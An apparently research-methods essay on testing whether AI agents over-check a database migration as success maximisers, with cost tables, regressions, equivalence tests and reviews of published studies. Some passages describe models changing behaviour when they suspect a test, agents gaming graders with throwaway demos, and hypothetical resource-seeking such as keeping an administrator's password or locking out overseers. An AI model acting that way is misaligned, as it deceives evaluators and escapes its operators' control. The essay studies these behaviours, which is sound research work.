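Agents usually work faster and more cheaply than people, so the same charge can be a small addition to an engineer's job and a large one to an agent's. Suppose the database job takes an engineer two hours at a dollar a minute, or $120, without safeguards. At Fable 5.2's prices, an agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 does it for $12. Each check also takes five minutes of the engineer's time ($5) or 50 cents' worth of the agent's tokens. The experimenter's charge comes on top of that:

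| Charge per check | Engineer's total per check | Share of the engineer's job | Agent's total per check | Share of the agent's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6 | 5% | $1.50 | 12.5% |
| $10 | $15 | 12.5% | $10.50 | 87.5% |
| $100 | $105 | 87.5% | $100.50 | 837.5% |

If the absolute price is equal, with a $10 charge for both, a check adds little to the cost of the engineer's job but nearly doubles the cost of the agent's. For an equal relative price, the experimenter compares the engineer at $10 with the agent at $1, because a check then adds 12.5% to the cost of either job. The engineer at $100 likewise corresponds to the agent at $10. One experiment can therefore provide both comparisons, although the charges match this neatly only if the agent's job and checks are cheaper than the engineer's by the same factor.

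For an employer, the right comparison is between agents and engineers facing the same dollar price for a check, since the company pays the same amount whoever runs it. Comparing them at the same price relative to the size of the job helps to explain behavior if people or models judge prices that way. An agent that runs fewer checks than an engineer when each check costs $10, but the same number when the relative price is equal, may be weighing the price against the size of the job.

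The experimenter should also calculate the price slope from the total price. When the charge rises from $1 to $100, the engineer's total rises by a factor of 17.5 and the agent's by a factor of 67. If the experimenter used only the charge, an engineer and an agent who both followed the cost-weighing rule perfectly would have apparent slopes of −0.39 and −0.57, and the engineer would wrongly appear less sensitive to cost.

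The agent's own costs must be measured, because they vary widely. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system that checks several attempts at a long task and selects one, costs $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Running the same procedure inside a command-line agent tripled the cost with Gemini.

### Work that somebody has already verified

The nine versions all start with a 5% chance of error. In an additional condition, someone else has already moved and verified the data, and the subject only has to delete the old copy. The remaining risk is one in ten billion and the loss would be $10 million, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent. Even a perfect $10 check would cost 10,000 times the expected loss it prevents.

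*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* makes the same point in general terms: the benefit of more checking is proportional to the chance that the incoming work is corrupt. This holds only while that chance is fixed, and it isn't fixed if an agent's own checking affects the quality of the work it later receives. The experimenter should therefore give every subject work that someone else has verified, so that they all start from the same risk.

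The weakness of this condition is that the subject has to accept a stated risk of one in ten billion, which no practical test could measure. The subject may think there is some chance that the verification report is wrong and the original 5% risk still applies. If that chance is more than 1 in 40,000, a $10 check that catches four errors in five is worth buying. A subject who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should buy three checks, which prevent expected losses of $400, $80 and $16, but not a fourth, which would prevent only $3.20. A few checks are therefore reasonable in this condition, but twenty would be hard to justify.

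Running the same condition with only $1,000 at stake reduces the problem. A $10 check is then worthwhile only if the subject thinks the report is at least 25% likely to be wrong. The experimenter can also make the report more credible by planting no errors in this condition and providing the logs of two complete comparisons by different programs.

### A larger budget with the same stakes

A second additional condition raises only the budget. With $100,000 at stake and checks at $10 each, the budget could be $200, $2,000 or $20,000. A cost-weighing agent makes four checks for $40 whatever the budget is, while a success maximizer spends it all on 20, 200 or 2,000 checks.

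A large budget could itself prompt more checking, because an engineer or agent given $20,000 for verification could reasonably infer that the company wants the work checked very thoroughly. The experimenter can weaken this inference by presenting the figure as the general spending limit on the company's cloud account and stating that the company keeps any unspent money. Engineers should work under the same three limits, because their behavior shows how much extra checking the inference alone produces. If engineers go from four checks to six and the agent goes from four to 300, the inference is a poor explanation for most of the agent's increase.

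### Did the subject notice and believe the conditions?

A flat slope is hard to interpret if the subject never read the price. Experimenters use manipulation checks to find out whether a change in conditions registered with the people or models in the study. The database experiment needs four:

| Question | How to find out | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did the subject notice the price? | Ask what a check cost, and see whether the log shows the price list being opened | Do not read a flat price slope as indifference to cost |
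| Did it believe the stakes? | Ask what would happen after a failed move, and who would pay | Report a response to a stated loss, not to a loss the subject believed in |
| Did it know its own error rate? | Ask how likely the new copy is to contain an error, and compare the answer with the true rate | Recalculate the best number of checks from the subject's estimate |
| Did it suspect a test? | Ask, and look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning | Compare the slopes at different levels of suspicion |

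Asking these questions during the job could prompt more checking. With a model, the experimenter can copy the session just before the deletion, ask the questions in the copy and let the original continue. Engineers have to answer afterwards, when they know what they did and may adjust their answers to fit.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) used follow-up experiments to rule out explanations that would make excessive re-testing reasonable. Its agents had a limited number of measurement slots in which to compare candidates before nominating one, and they used most of the slots on candidates they had already measured. They might have avoided new candidates because a rejected one would waste a slot. But when rejections no longer used up a slot, re-tests still took at least 74.8% of the slots for every model and condition, compared with about 24% under a simple guessing rule.

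The agents might also have misunderstood how the study would score them, so the researchers ran a version that told them the score was the true value of the final pick. The share of re-tests changed by less than 1.1 percentage points in five of six cases. The researchers also reran the original instructions on the same day to check whether the models had changed. The database experiment could similarly make checks free in one condition and see whether the agent makes more of them.

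### Agents that recognize a test

Suspicion is the hardest of the four to handle, because recent models often recognize evaluations. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding work, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in its own environments and found rates of 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The tests differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that an experimenter should adapt the database job from a real work order instead of inventing one.

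The trend varies between models. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, while its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is in line with its predecessors. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to link test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this does not show how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

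Experiments that alter a model's beliefs are better evidence of an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes researchers editing a model's reasoning. Covert behavior increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic finding that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior.

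These studies measured misbehavior, not safeguards, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower the number of checks it adds. It may add checks to appear careful to a grader, or skip them because it believes nothing real is at risk. OpenAI warns that careless behavior can come from a mistaken belief that the environment is a toy. Anthropic now measures a related danger, harmful actions by a model that has concluded its situation is not real.

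An agent's suspicion that it is being tested would distort the comparison most if it grew with the stakes, and a $10 million database left to an unsupervised agent does look suspicious. Suppose checks cost $10 each, and the agent would normally make one when $1,000 is at stake and seven when $10 million is. If it suspects a test in 10% of the low-stakes runs and 50% of the high-stakes runs, and makes no checks in those runs, the averages fall to 0.9 and 3.5. The stakes slope falls from 0.65 to 0.28, even though the agent weighs costs correctly whenever it believes the task is real.

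The experimenter should therefore report how often the model suspected a test in each of the nine cells. Dropping those runs gives a useful comparison but doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may be the runs in which the model thinks hardest. When OpenAI tried this with its replayed tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehavior than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. A model may also recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

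The engineers always know they are taking part in research, because they agreed to it. The closest match is to tell the agent this in the same words, without mentioning that the study concerns safeguards. A second set of runs that doesn't mention the research would show how the agent behaves when it has less reason to think that someone is studying it.

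## Which differences count as evidence of maximizing

The experiment counts the safeguards in every engineer's job and every agent run, across nine combinations of stakes and price. The analysis has to compare how these counts change with stakes and price as well as their averages, because the averages alone can mislead. If the engineers behave exactly as the reference model predicts, they make 4.33 checks on average. An agent that always makes five checks comes closer to that average than an agent that responds to stakes and price just as the engineers do but makes one more check each time.

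### Comparing the slopes

A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others. The experimenter can fit this one to all the counts together:

n = a + b·ln L + d·ln c + G·(e + f·ln L + g·ln c) + person + task

Here n is the number of independent safeguards, so three identical row counts add only one to n because they miss the same errors. L is the loss if the move fails, c is the total price of a check, and G is 1 for the agent and 0 for an engineer. For engineers the bracket disappears, so b is their stakes slope and d is their price slope. The interactions f and g are how much the agent's slopes differ from the engineers'. If the experimenter measures L and c relative to the middle cell, e is the difference between the agent's and the engineers' number of safeguards in that cell.

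Testing for an interaction between group and condition can reveal a difference that a comparison under one condition would miss. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used such a test to compare how people and language models reason about conditional sentences. In the reference condition, their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.54). But an experimental change in the prompt cut the models' odds of a correct answer, relative to people's, by a factor of about 24.

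The regression should use the count itself, although standard methods for counts often use its logarithm. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example with reaction times. A related word speeds up younger adults by 100 milliseconds (from 700 to 600) and older adults by 130 (from 910 to 780), but on a logarithmic scale the two effects are identical. In the database job, taking logarithms could create a false difference. Suppose that, as the stakes rise, the engineers go from one check to seven and an agent goes from two to eight. Both add six checks, as the reference model predicts for agents with the same slope. But a logarithmic scale compares ratios, and the engineers' count rises sevenfold while the agent's rises only fourfold, so the agent would wrongly seem less sensitive to the stakes.

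**The person term** allows for an engineer who is cautious on every job. Deciding what counts as a person is harder with AI agents. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) treated each of 566 runs of GPT-5 as a separate participant alongside 172 people, whereas the study of conditional sentences treated each model as a single participant. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that repeated runs of the same prompt sample from the same distribution, so they support conclusions only about that model. Forty runs of one agent are therefore good evidence about that agent but very little evidence about AI agents in general.

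**The task term** accounts for a database that makes everyone cautious. It has to identify the individual database, because a term for the general type of task makes little difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of six models gave p = 0.013 when the analysis ignored which question each answer was for, and p = 0.009 when it included only the question's category. Only a term for each question reproduced the result of the method designed for repeated questions.

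The experimenter must also decide how widely the conclusion should apply. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Likewise, "this agent adds more checks than engineers when moving these three databases" is a narrower claim than "this agent adds more checks than engineers when moving databases in general". The broader claim has a wider margin of error because three other databases might have given a different result.

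With only a few runs in each cell, separate estimates for each person and database would be unreliable. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends multilevel models, which improve each estimate by drawing on the others and can work with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the data's hierarchical structure give biased estimates, which may make AI models seem to differ when they don't.

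Finally, the analysis must allow for the cap on checks. The regression should treat a count of 20 under a limit of 20 as a lower bound. Some runs should also have a limit of 40, and the regression should include a term for how each group responds to the higher limit.

### Three invented agents

Suppose the engineers' counts match the reference model's table, and three invented agents do the same jobs with a limit of 20 checks. Agent A makes one more check than the engineers in every cell. Agent B makes five checks in every cell. Agent C uses all twenty, each of a different kind, and asks for more. The regression would give:

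| Agent | Average count | Difference from engineers' average | Difference in stakes slope | Difference in price slope | Extra checks if the limit rises to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.33 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | +0.67 | −0.65 | +0.65 | 0 |
| C | 20 | +15.67 | −0.65 | +0.65 | +20 |

(The engineers' own slopes come out at 0.65 and −0.65 instead of 0.62 and −0.62, because checks come in whole numbers.)

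Agent A may make more mistakes than the engineers. In the reference model, an error rate five times higher justifies exactly one extra check in every cell, because that check lowers the risk from 25% to 5%, the engineers' starting risk. The experimenter can test this explanation by comparing A's unchecked copies with the original.

Real agents' error rates can be far higher on difficult work. For the ten agents that Luo, Wei and colleagues studied, the first complete solution was right only 31.93% of the time on average, and their checking missed 39% of the wrong solutions. If a single check on the database missed that many errors, a cost-weighing agent would make seven checks in the middle cell instead of four, and its stakes slope would be about 1.06 instead of 0.62. If 68% of its moves also contained an error, it would make nine checks. An agent can therefore make twice as many checks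 as the engineers, and respond more steeply to the stakes, while still weighing costs properly.

Agent B's average looks the most human, but its choices make less sense than A's. When $1,000 is at stake and checks cost $100 each, it spends $500 to guard against an expected loss of $50. When $10 million is at stake and checks cost $1 each, it stops with an expected loss of $160, although four more checks would have reduced that to 26 cents. A success maximizer would also have used the fifteen permitted checks that B left unused. B could be following a habit, or it could be a satisficer with a standard of, say, one failure in 20,000. Testing B with weaker checks would distinguish the two explanations. If each check missed half the errors, a satisficer with that standard would need ten checks, while an agent following a habit would still make five.

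Agent C's slopes differ from the engineers' by exactly as much as B's do. The number of checks it makes and its response to the limit set C apart. In the cell with the lowest stakes and the highest price, it spends $2,000 on checks to prevent a failure that would cost $1,000. Pessimism about errors can't justify this, because even a certain failure would cost only half as much as the checks. At the reference error rate, the twentieth check would be worth $100 only if the failure would cost about $48 quadrillion.

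### Showing that an agent behaves like people

In real data, A's slopes would never match the engineers' exactly, so the experimenter would have to show that the difference is too small to matter. A statistically insignificant result does not show this, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi K2 Thinking on 500 software issues with and without an instruction not to write new test files. The model solved 13 fewer issues with the instruction. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval ran from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better, so Chen and colleagues say that the comparison does not establish equal effectiveness.

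Equivalence testing checks whether a difference is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference at or below the negative margin, and the other whether they rule out one at or above the positive margin. If both succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent, and sparse data may fail to show either a difference or equivalence.

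The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points to compare its most similar models, because the gap between those and the next group was 30 to 48 points. For the database job, one check is a sensible margin, since total cost barely changes within one check of the best number. If counts have a standard deviation of 2 checks, Lakens's table implies 70 observations per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is no true difference. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.05 as a typical margin for standardized effects. Here that would be a tenth of a check, and the experimenter would need almost 7,000 observations per group to detect a difference too small to matter.

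Comparing slopes requires more data. A margin of 0.22 allows a difference of one check for every hundredfold change in stakes or price. By the same calculation, the experimenter would need about 100 jobs per group for the stakes slope and about 410 for the price slope, which is harder to estimate because the prices cover a narrower range. If each engineer does three jobs, the price slope requires roughly 137 engineers. Many experiments will therefore be able to show that an agent responds to the stakes as people do, but will be too small to show whether it also responds to price as they do.

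The ordinary equivalence test cannot support a conclusion about an agent like C. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which can also show that a difference lies above or below the margin, with no loss of statistical power. Even an agent that passes an equivalence test could still be somewhat indifferent to cost. In the reference model, one extra check corresponds to a fivefold change in the price, so an agent that counts each of the company's dollars as 20 cents would stay within one check of the engineers.

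### Ranking the signs

A sign is strong evidence of maximizing if few other rules would produce it. The signs below are in order from strongest to weakest by that standard. The order comes from the reference model and from reasoning about the other rules. No experiment has measured how often maximizing and non-maximizing agents show each sign.

| Sign | Strength | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
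| Spending grows with the budget and not with the stakes | Strong | The agent takes a large budget as a request for thoroughness |
| The agent seeks resources or access that nobody offered, to protect the result | Strong | An instruction to succeed by any means |
| The agent pays for checks after the risk has become negligible | Strong | It doubts that the risk is really so low |
| The agent ignores a price that it demonstrably understands | Strong when the count is also high | A fixed standard or a habit |
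| The count is higher, but the slopes are normal | Weak | More errors, weaker checks or cheaper checks |
| The agent follows a fixed routine | Weak | Training |
| The agent repeats a check that can't find anything new | Weak | Poor judgment, or a loop |

The budget comes first because the success maximizer is the only rule in the reference model that uses more checks when the limit rises. Some ways of seeking resources are stronger evidence than others. C's request for a higher limit is weaker evidence because it leaves the decision with the company. Opening a second cloud account to run more comparisons would be much stronger evidence, as would keeping an administrator's password to go on inspecting the database after the job. Agents don't seem to ask for more resources or access without a reason. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that none of its agents requested expanded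 capabilities in 18 runs without a task, though those agents had no result to protect and newer models may behave differently.

The already-verified condition gives the clearest cases of an agent paying to reduce a negligible risk, as long as the agent believes the verification report. For the fourth sign, the experimenter has to show that the agent understands the price. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a lack of ability can look like the absence of a goal. Likewise, poor arithmetic can look like indifference to cost. One way to tell them apart is to copy the session and ask the agent how many checks a colleague should buy on the same terms. If C answers "four" and then buys twenty, it can do the calculation but doesn't act on it.

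A higher count of checks is weak evidence of maximizing, partly because extra checks may offer little protection. Dipongkor et al. (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, found that pull requests made with an agent's help add tests more often than human ones, but modify or delete existing tests less often. They suggest that agents may have instructions to add tests, or that developers may give agents work that needs new ones. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes) add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a simple stand-in for a real component, so a test that uses one can pass even when the real component is broken. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that models write fewer and more precise tests as they improve.

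Agents' routines can differ widely for no obvious reason. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the 500 software issues and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%, yet GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and MiniMax M2 61.0%. Test writing varied much more between models than between the issues a model solved and those it didn't. The models date from late 2025, but an agent that writes tests on nearly every issue probably does so out of habit, like agent B.

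Useless actions don't necessarily reveal a goal either. Arghal and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes, some of which had a door that needed a key. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short, it collected the useless key 67.3% of the time. This is most likely because keys usually matter in mazes, just as row counts usually matter when moving a database.

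### Testing the innocent explanations

Four ordinary causes could make an agent add too many safeguards, and each predicts a different response to a further experiment.

**Habit from training.** Training may have rewarded agents for checking so often that they now check regardless of the circumstances. The ten agents in Luo, Wei and colleagues' study verified almost every complete solution, although the basic prompt never told them to. An experimenter can test for habit by making the usual check useless. The experimenter would tell the agent that the copying tool never loses rows but sometimes garbles addresses, and would plant only garbled addresses as errors. An agent acting from habit would keep counting rows. A success maximizer would stop counting rows and compare addresses in as many different ways as the limit allows. A cost-weighing agent would also switch to comparing addresses,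 but would stop when another comparison was no longer worth making.

An agent may add checks freely because nobody has told it that they cost anything. The follow-up test charges every check to the company's account, including computing time and the minutes colleagues spend reading reports, and shows the agent the balance after each one. If the number of checks falls to the engineers' level, the agent was ignoring only the costs that nobody had mentioned. If the agent still adds twenty checks, this explanation fails. Paying for a second job from the same account makes the cost more concrete, because each unnecessary check on the first database leaves less money for the second job.

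An agent may add checks because it doubts its own work, and it may have good reason not to trust a check that finds no problem. In Luo, Wei and colleagues' study, only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own verification were right. To test for doubt, the experimenter can have the agent check copies made by engineers and the engineers check copies made by the agent, with everyone knowing who made each copy. If agent A makes an extra check only on its own copies, doubt explains the difference. If the engineers also add a check when they receive A's copies, that would suggest A's doubt is justified. Doubt can't explain the number of checks agent C makes, because even an agent certain of an error needs only about two more checks than the engineers.

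**An instruction to be thorough.** Agents often work under instructions that the person assigning the task never sees. OpenAI's coding guide for GPT-5 advised developers to avoid overly firm language such as "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". PromptHub, which makes tools for managing prompts, reports that a similar passage in the coding tool Cursor led GPT-5 to run repetitive searches, and that softer wording reduced the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file changed its behavior on 93.2% of the issues. It wrote 19.8% more text but solved the same number of issues, because it solved 27 it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The experimenter should therefore repeat the job without any standing instructions, then add one sentence that asks for either thoroughness or economy. Giving engineers the same sentences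 would show how large a response is normal.

The extra checks may have more than one cause, so the experimenter should also combine the changes. Suppose C makes twenty checks in the original job, twelve when it sees the bill, and five when the instruction to be thorough is also removed. It then makes only one more check than the engineers, which its error rate may explain. If C still makes twenty after all four follow-ups, and forty when the limit is forty, few explanations other than maximizing remain.

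### Too few safeguards

Maximizing can also lead to too few safeguards. An agent that aims only to finish quickly would make no checks in any of the nine cells, even when $10 million is at stake and a check costs a dollar, because every check delays it. The regression would show two flat slopes, as it does for C, but at zero checks. Someone looking only for excessive checking would conclude that this agent is careless or modest and miss that it is maximizing speed.

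An agent that maximizes a grader's score may protect whatever the grader measures and neglect the rest. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had to build a library, a reusable piece of software. When the agents could run the grader's tests as they worked, they passed by writing the tested behavior into a throwaway demonstration, while the requested library was unused or missing. Similarly, if the grader in the database job compares only row totals, the agent might count the rows ten times and never look at the addresses, which would seem both overcautious and negligent.

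Every verdict must therefore name the supposed objective. "C maximizes" is too vague to test. "C maximizes the probability that this move succeeds and gives no weight to the company's money" can be tested by how C responds to prices, budgets and limits. "C maximizes its score" needs a different test. If the experimenter announces that the grader will now compare addresses instead of row totals, an agent that cares about its score should change its checks at once. The company's risk is the same as before, so an agent that cares about the data has no reason to change its checks.

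### How far the evidence should move an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should change someone's belief that an agent is maximizing. The person states that belief as odds, then multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the finding is if the agent is maximizing than if it isn't.

Suppose that, before the experiment, someone thinks there is a 5% probability that C maximizes the success of the move whatever it costs. The odds are then 1 to 19. In the experiment, C makes many more checks than the engineers, which is twice as likely if C is a maximizer as if it isn't. That raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. C's spending also grows with the budget and not with the stakes. If 60% of maximizers and 10% of other agents would do that, the odds rise sixfold to 12 to 19, a probability of about 39%.

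Even after two findings that both point toward maximizing, C is probably not a maximizer. If C's spending had not risen with the budget, the second factor would have been 40% divided by 90%, and the probability would have dropped to 4.5%, slightly below its starting value.

The final probability also depends heavily on the initial one. Given the same two findings, someone who started at 1% would end at 11%, and someone who started at 20% would end at 75%. An experimenter should therefore publish the factors as well as a final probability, so that readers can apply the factors to their own initial probability.

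Multiplying by two and then by six is correct only if the second factor already takes the first finding into account. An instruction to be thorough could cause both a high count and a tendency to spend whatever is available. Suppose 40% of non-maximizing agents with high counts, rather than 10%, would increase their spending with the budget. The second factor is then only 1.5, and the final probability is about 14%. The follow-up experiments are valuable because they can rule out this explanation. If C still spends the whole budget after the experimenter removes the instruction, the finding deserves a larger factor.

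### What a match with people leaves open

If another agent, D, passes the equivalence tests for both slopes and the level, this is evidence that D is not indifferent to cost in the conditions the experimenter tried. But D could match the engineers for other reasons.

D may be imitating people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects from psychology experiments and 46% to 63% of interaction effects. It describes this similarity as consistent with training on large amounts of human text. *Representation Without Control* (2026) adds that a model can reproduce a human pattern through an entirely different mechanism. D might have learned from engineers' reports that people make about four checks on a job of this size, and copied that number without comparing any loss with any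 price.

An agent that imitates people and one that weighs costs should behave differently where people make predictable errors. If engineers respond too weakly to prices, as buyers do in the newsvendor problem, an imitator reproduces their error, while a cost-weighing agent comes closer to the optimum. The experimenter could also invent a safeguard that no manual describes and give it an unusual price, so that an agent that only copies people has no example to follow.

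D may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave as if aligned whenever that serves those goals. For example, an agent that wanted more access later would have a motive to look economical. Comparing runs in which D is more or less suspicious of a test helps, but a match in the least suspicious runs is only as reliable as the experimenter's ability to detect suspicion.

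Finally, D may have had no opportunity to do anything extreme. The agent in Bostrom's argument builds computers to look for obscure ways it might have failed, while D can choose only from a list of database checks. The larger-budget condition lets D choose more of those checks, but it doesn't show what D would do if it controlled the company's whole data centre, where a single decision could add much more certainty than any check on the list.

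### Can behavior reveal a goal?

A deeper objection is that no set of counts can settle what an agent's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because any behavior fits many goals that differ only in detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Researchers can test one of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but a finer distinction always remains untested.

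C's twenty checks also fit more than one goal. C could be trying to make the move succeed, to never take the blame for a failure, or to produce an impressive log. An experiment could help distinguish these goals. For example, if C makes fewer checks when nobody will read the log, it probably cared about the log. Other possibilities would remain, such as a goal of success in this job only, or in every job that C has ever done.

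Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss cases where an action makes no difference to the supposed goal. If a mouse will end up in the same place whichever way it turns, random wandering looks just like purposeful movement. Similarly, if checks in the database job are free and take no time, we can't tell how an agent that weighs costs values money from the fact that it ran twenty of them. Varying the price of checks reduces this problem but not the first one.

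Beliefs also complicate the inference. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), which analyzed 17,400 episodes from agents with 36 different profiles, treats motivations and beliefs separately because they affect behavior in different ways. In the reference model, however, partial indifference to money and an exaggerated estimate of the loss produce the same counts. Asking the agent about the loss helps only if its answers are accurate.

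Another approach is to look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, on GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes. The probes recovered a rough map that included the position of the goal, along with plans several steps long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them. A similar probe might one day recover an agent's estimate of the remaining risk, which would help to show whether it adds checks because it still has doubts or because it disregards their cost. But finding a map and a plan does not show what the model is ultimately trying to achieve, and the mazes were far simpler than a database move.

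Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognizable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is limited, because they examined the raw weights of very simple networks, while Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a working language model. But it shows that two systems can do the same job with internals that look unrelated.

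The objection seems right about what the verdict can mean. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and the regression measures that fit. Calling C a success maximizer means this rule predicts C's counts better than the alternatives. Rajcic and Søgaard don't dismiss such measures, as long as researchers state their assumptions, and they favor observing agents in realistic simulations. A company deciding how large a budget to give C needs only a good prediction of its spending, whatever C's goals really are.

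Predictions about an agent are less reliable in conditions unlike those in which it was observed. C's behavior is good evidence that it will use forty checks when the limit is forty, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with administrator access to the company's other systems, where protecting the result could mean locking out the people who might change it.

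## What existing studies of agents show

Agents A, B and C are invented, and no published study has tested a real agent on all nine versions of the database job. But researchers have made agents pay to look things up, changed the cost of spare stock, counted the tests in thousands of code changes and measured how long models keep pursuing a goal. Most of the agents they studied behave more like B, which makes five checks regardless of the stakes or price, than like C, which uses every available check.

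### Paying to look something up

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) reduced an agent's reward whenever it gathered information. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before acting or skip this step. In one task, it answered 1,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects, either from memory or after retrieving a passage from a search system. A correct answer earned the full reward if it came from memory, but only 10% to 65% of it, depending on the question, if the agent had used retrieval.

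Retrieval differs a little from a check because it can supply the answer as well as confirm it, but the agent faces the same kind of choice as an engineer deciding whether to run another row count. Retrieval is worthwhile if the chance of a correct answer afterwards, multiplied by the fraction of the reward that remains, is at least the chance of a correct answer from memory. When the model retrieved for every question, it was right 57.8% of the time. If that is its chance on any question and retrieval halves the reward, it should retrieve only if its chance of answering correctly from memory is at most 28.9%. If retrieval leaves a fifth of the reward, the threshold falls to 11.6%.

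| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model with reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning on, with an estimate of its own accuracy | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

With reasoning off, the model retrieved almost every time, whatever the penalty for retrieving, and gave the most correct answers. Habit explains these results better than the idea that the model was a success maximizer, accepting any loss of reward for a better chance of being right. When the model reasoned before acting, it retrieved for only 61.4% of the questions, although the task and the reward were the same. A success maximizer would have no reason to retrieve less after reasoning.

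Doubt about its own memory doesn't explain the model's near-constant retrieval either. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its answers from memory, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 61.8 percentage points. Since it answered only 22.6% of questions correctly from memory, most of that gap must be overconfidence, which should make the model retrieve too rarely.

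With reasoning on, the model still responded only weakly to the price. It tended to answer if a plausible candidate came to mind and to retrieve otherwise. The researchers then corrected its confidence figures using its past results and gave it the corrected figure with each question. The overall share of retrievals hardly changed, but the model now retrieved much more often when the price was low and less often when it was high. Comparing only the totals, 61.4% and 65.3%, would have missed this improvement.

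### Testing first at every price

The model responded even less to the size of the penalties in a coding task. It had to load a data file without being told which character separated the columns, which one marked quotations, or whether to skip the first row. It could run a test that revealed one of these details, or just try some code. Each test and each attempt reduced the reward by a percentage, and Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for an attempt relative to the penalty for a test.

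The file's name gave a clue to each feature of the format, and each clue was right about 67% of the time. Suppose each test leaves 64% of the remaining reward and each attempt leaves 80%. Testing all three features and then making an attempt leaves 21% of the reward. An attempt based only on the clues leaves 80% but succeeds 30% of the time if the clues are independent, so its expected reward is 24%. Guessing is therefore better in this case, even for an agent that gives up after one failure. Testing first is usually better when an attempt reduces the reward much more than a test does.

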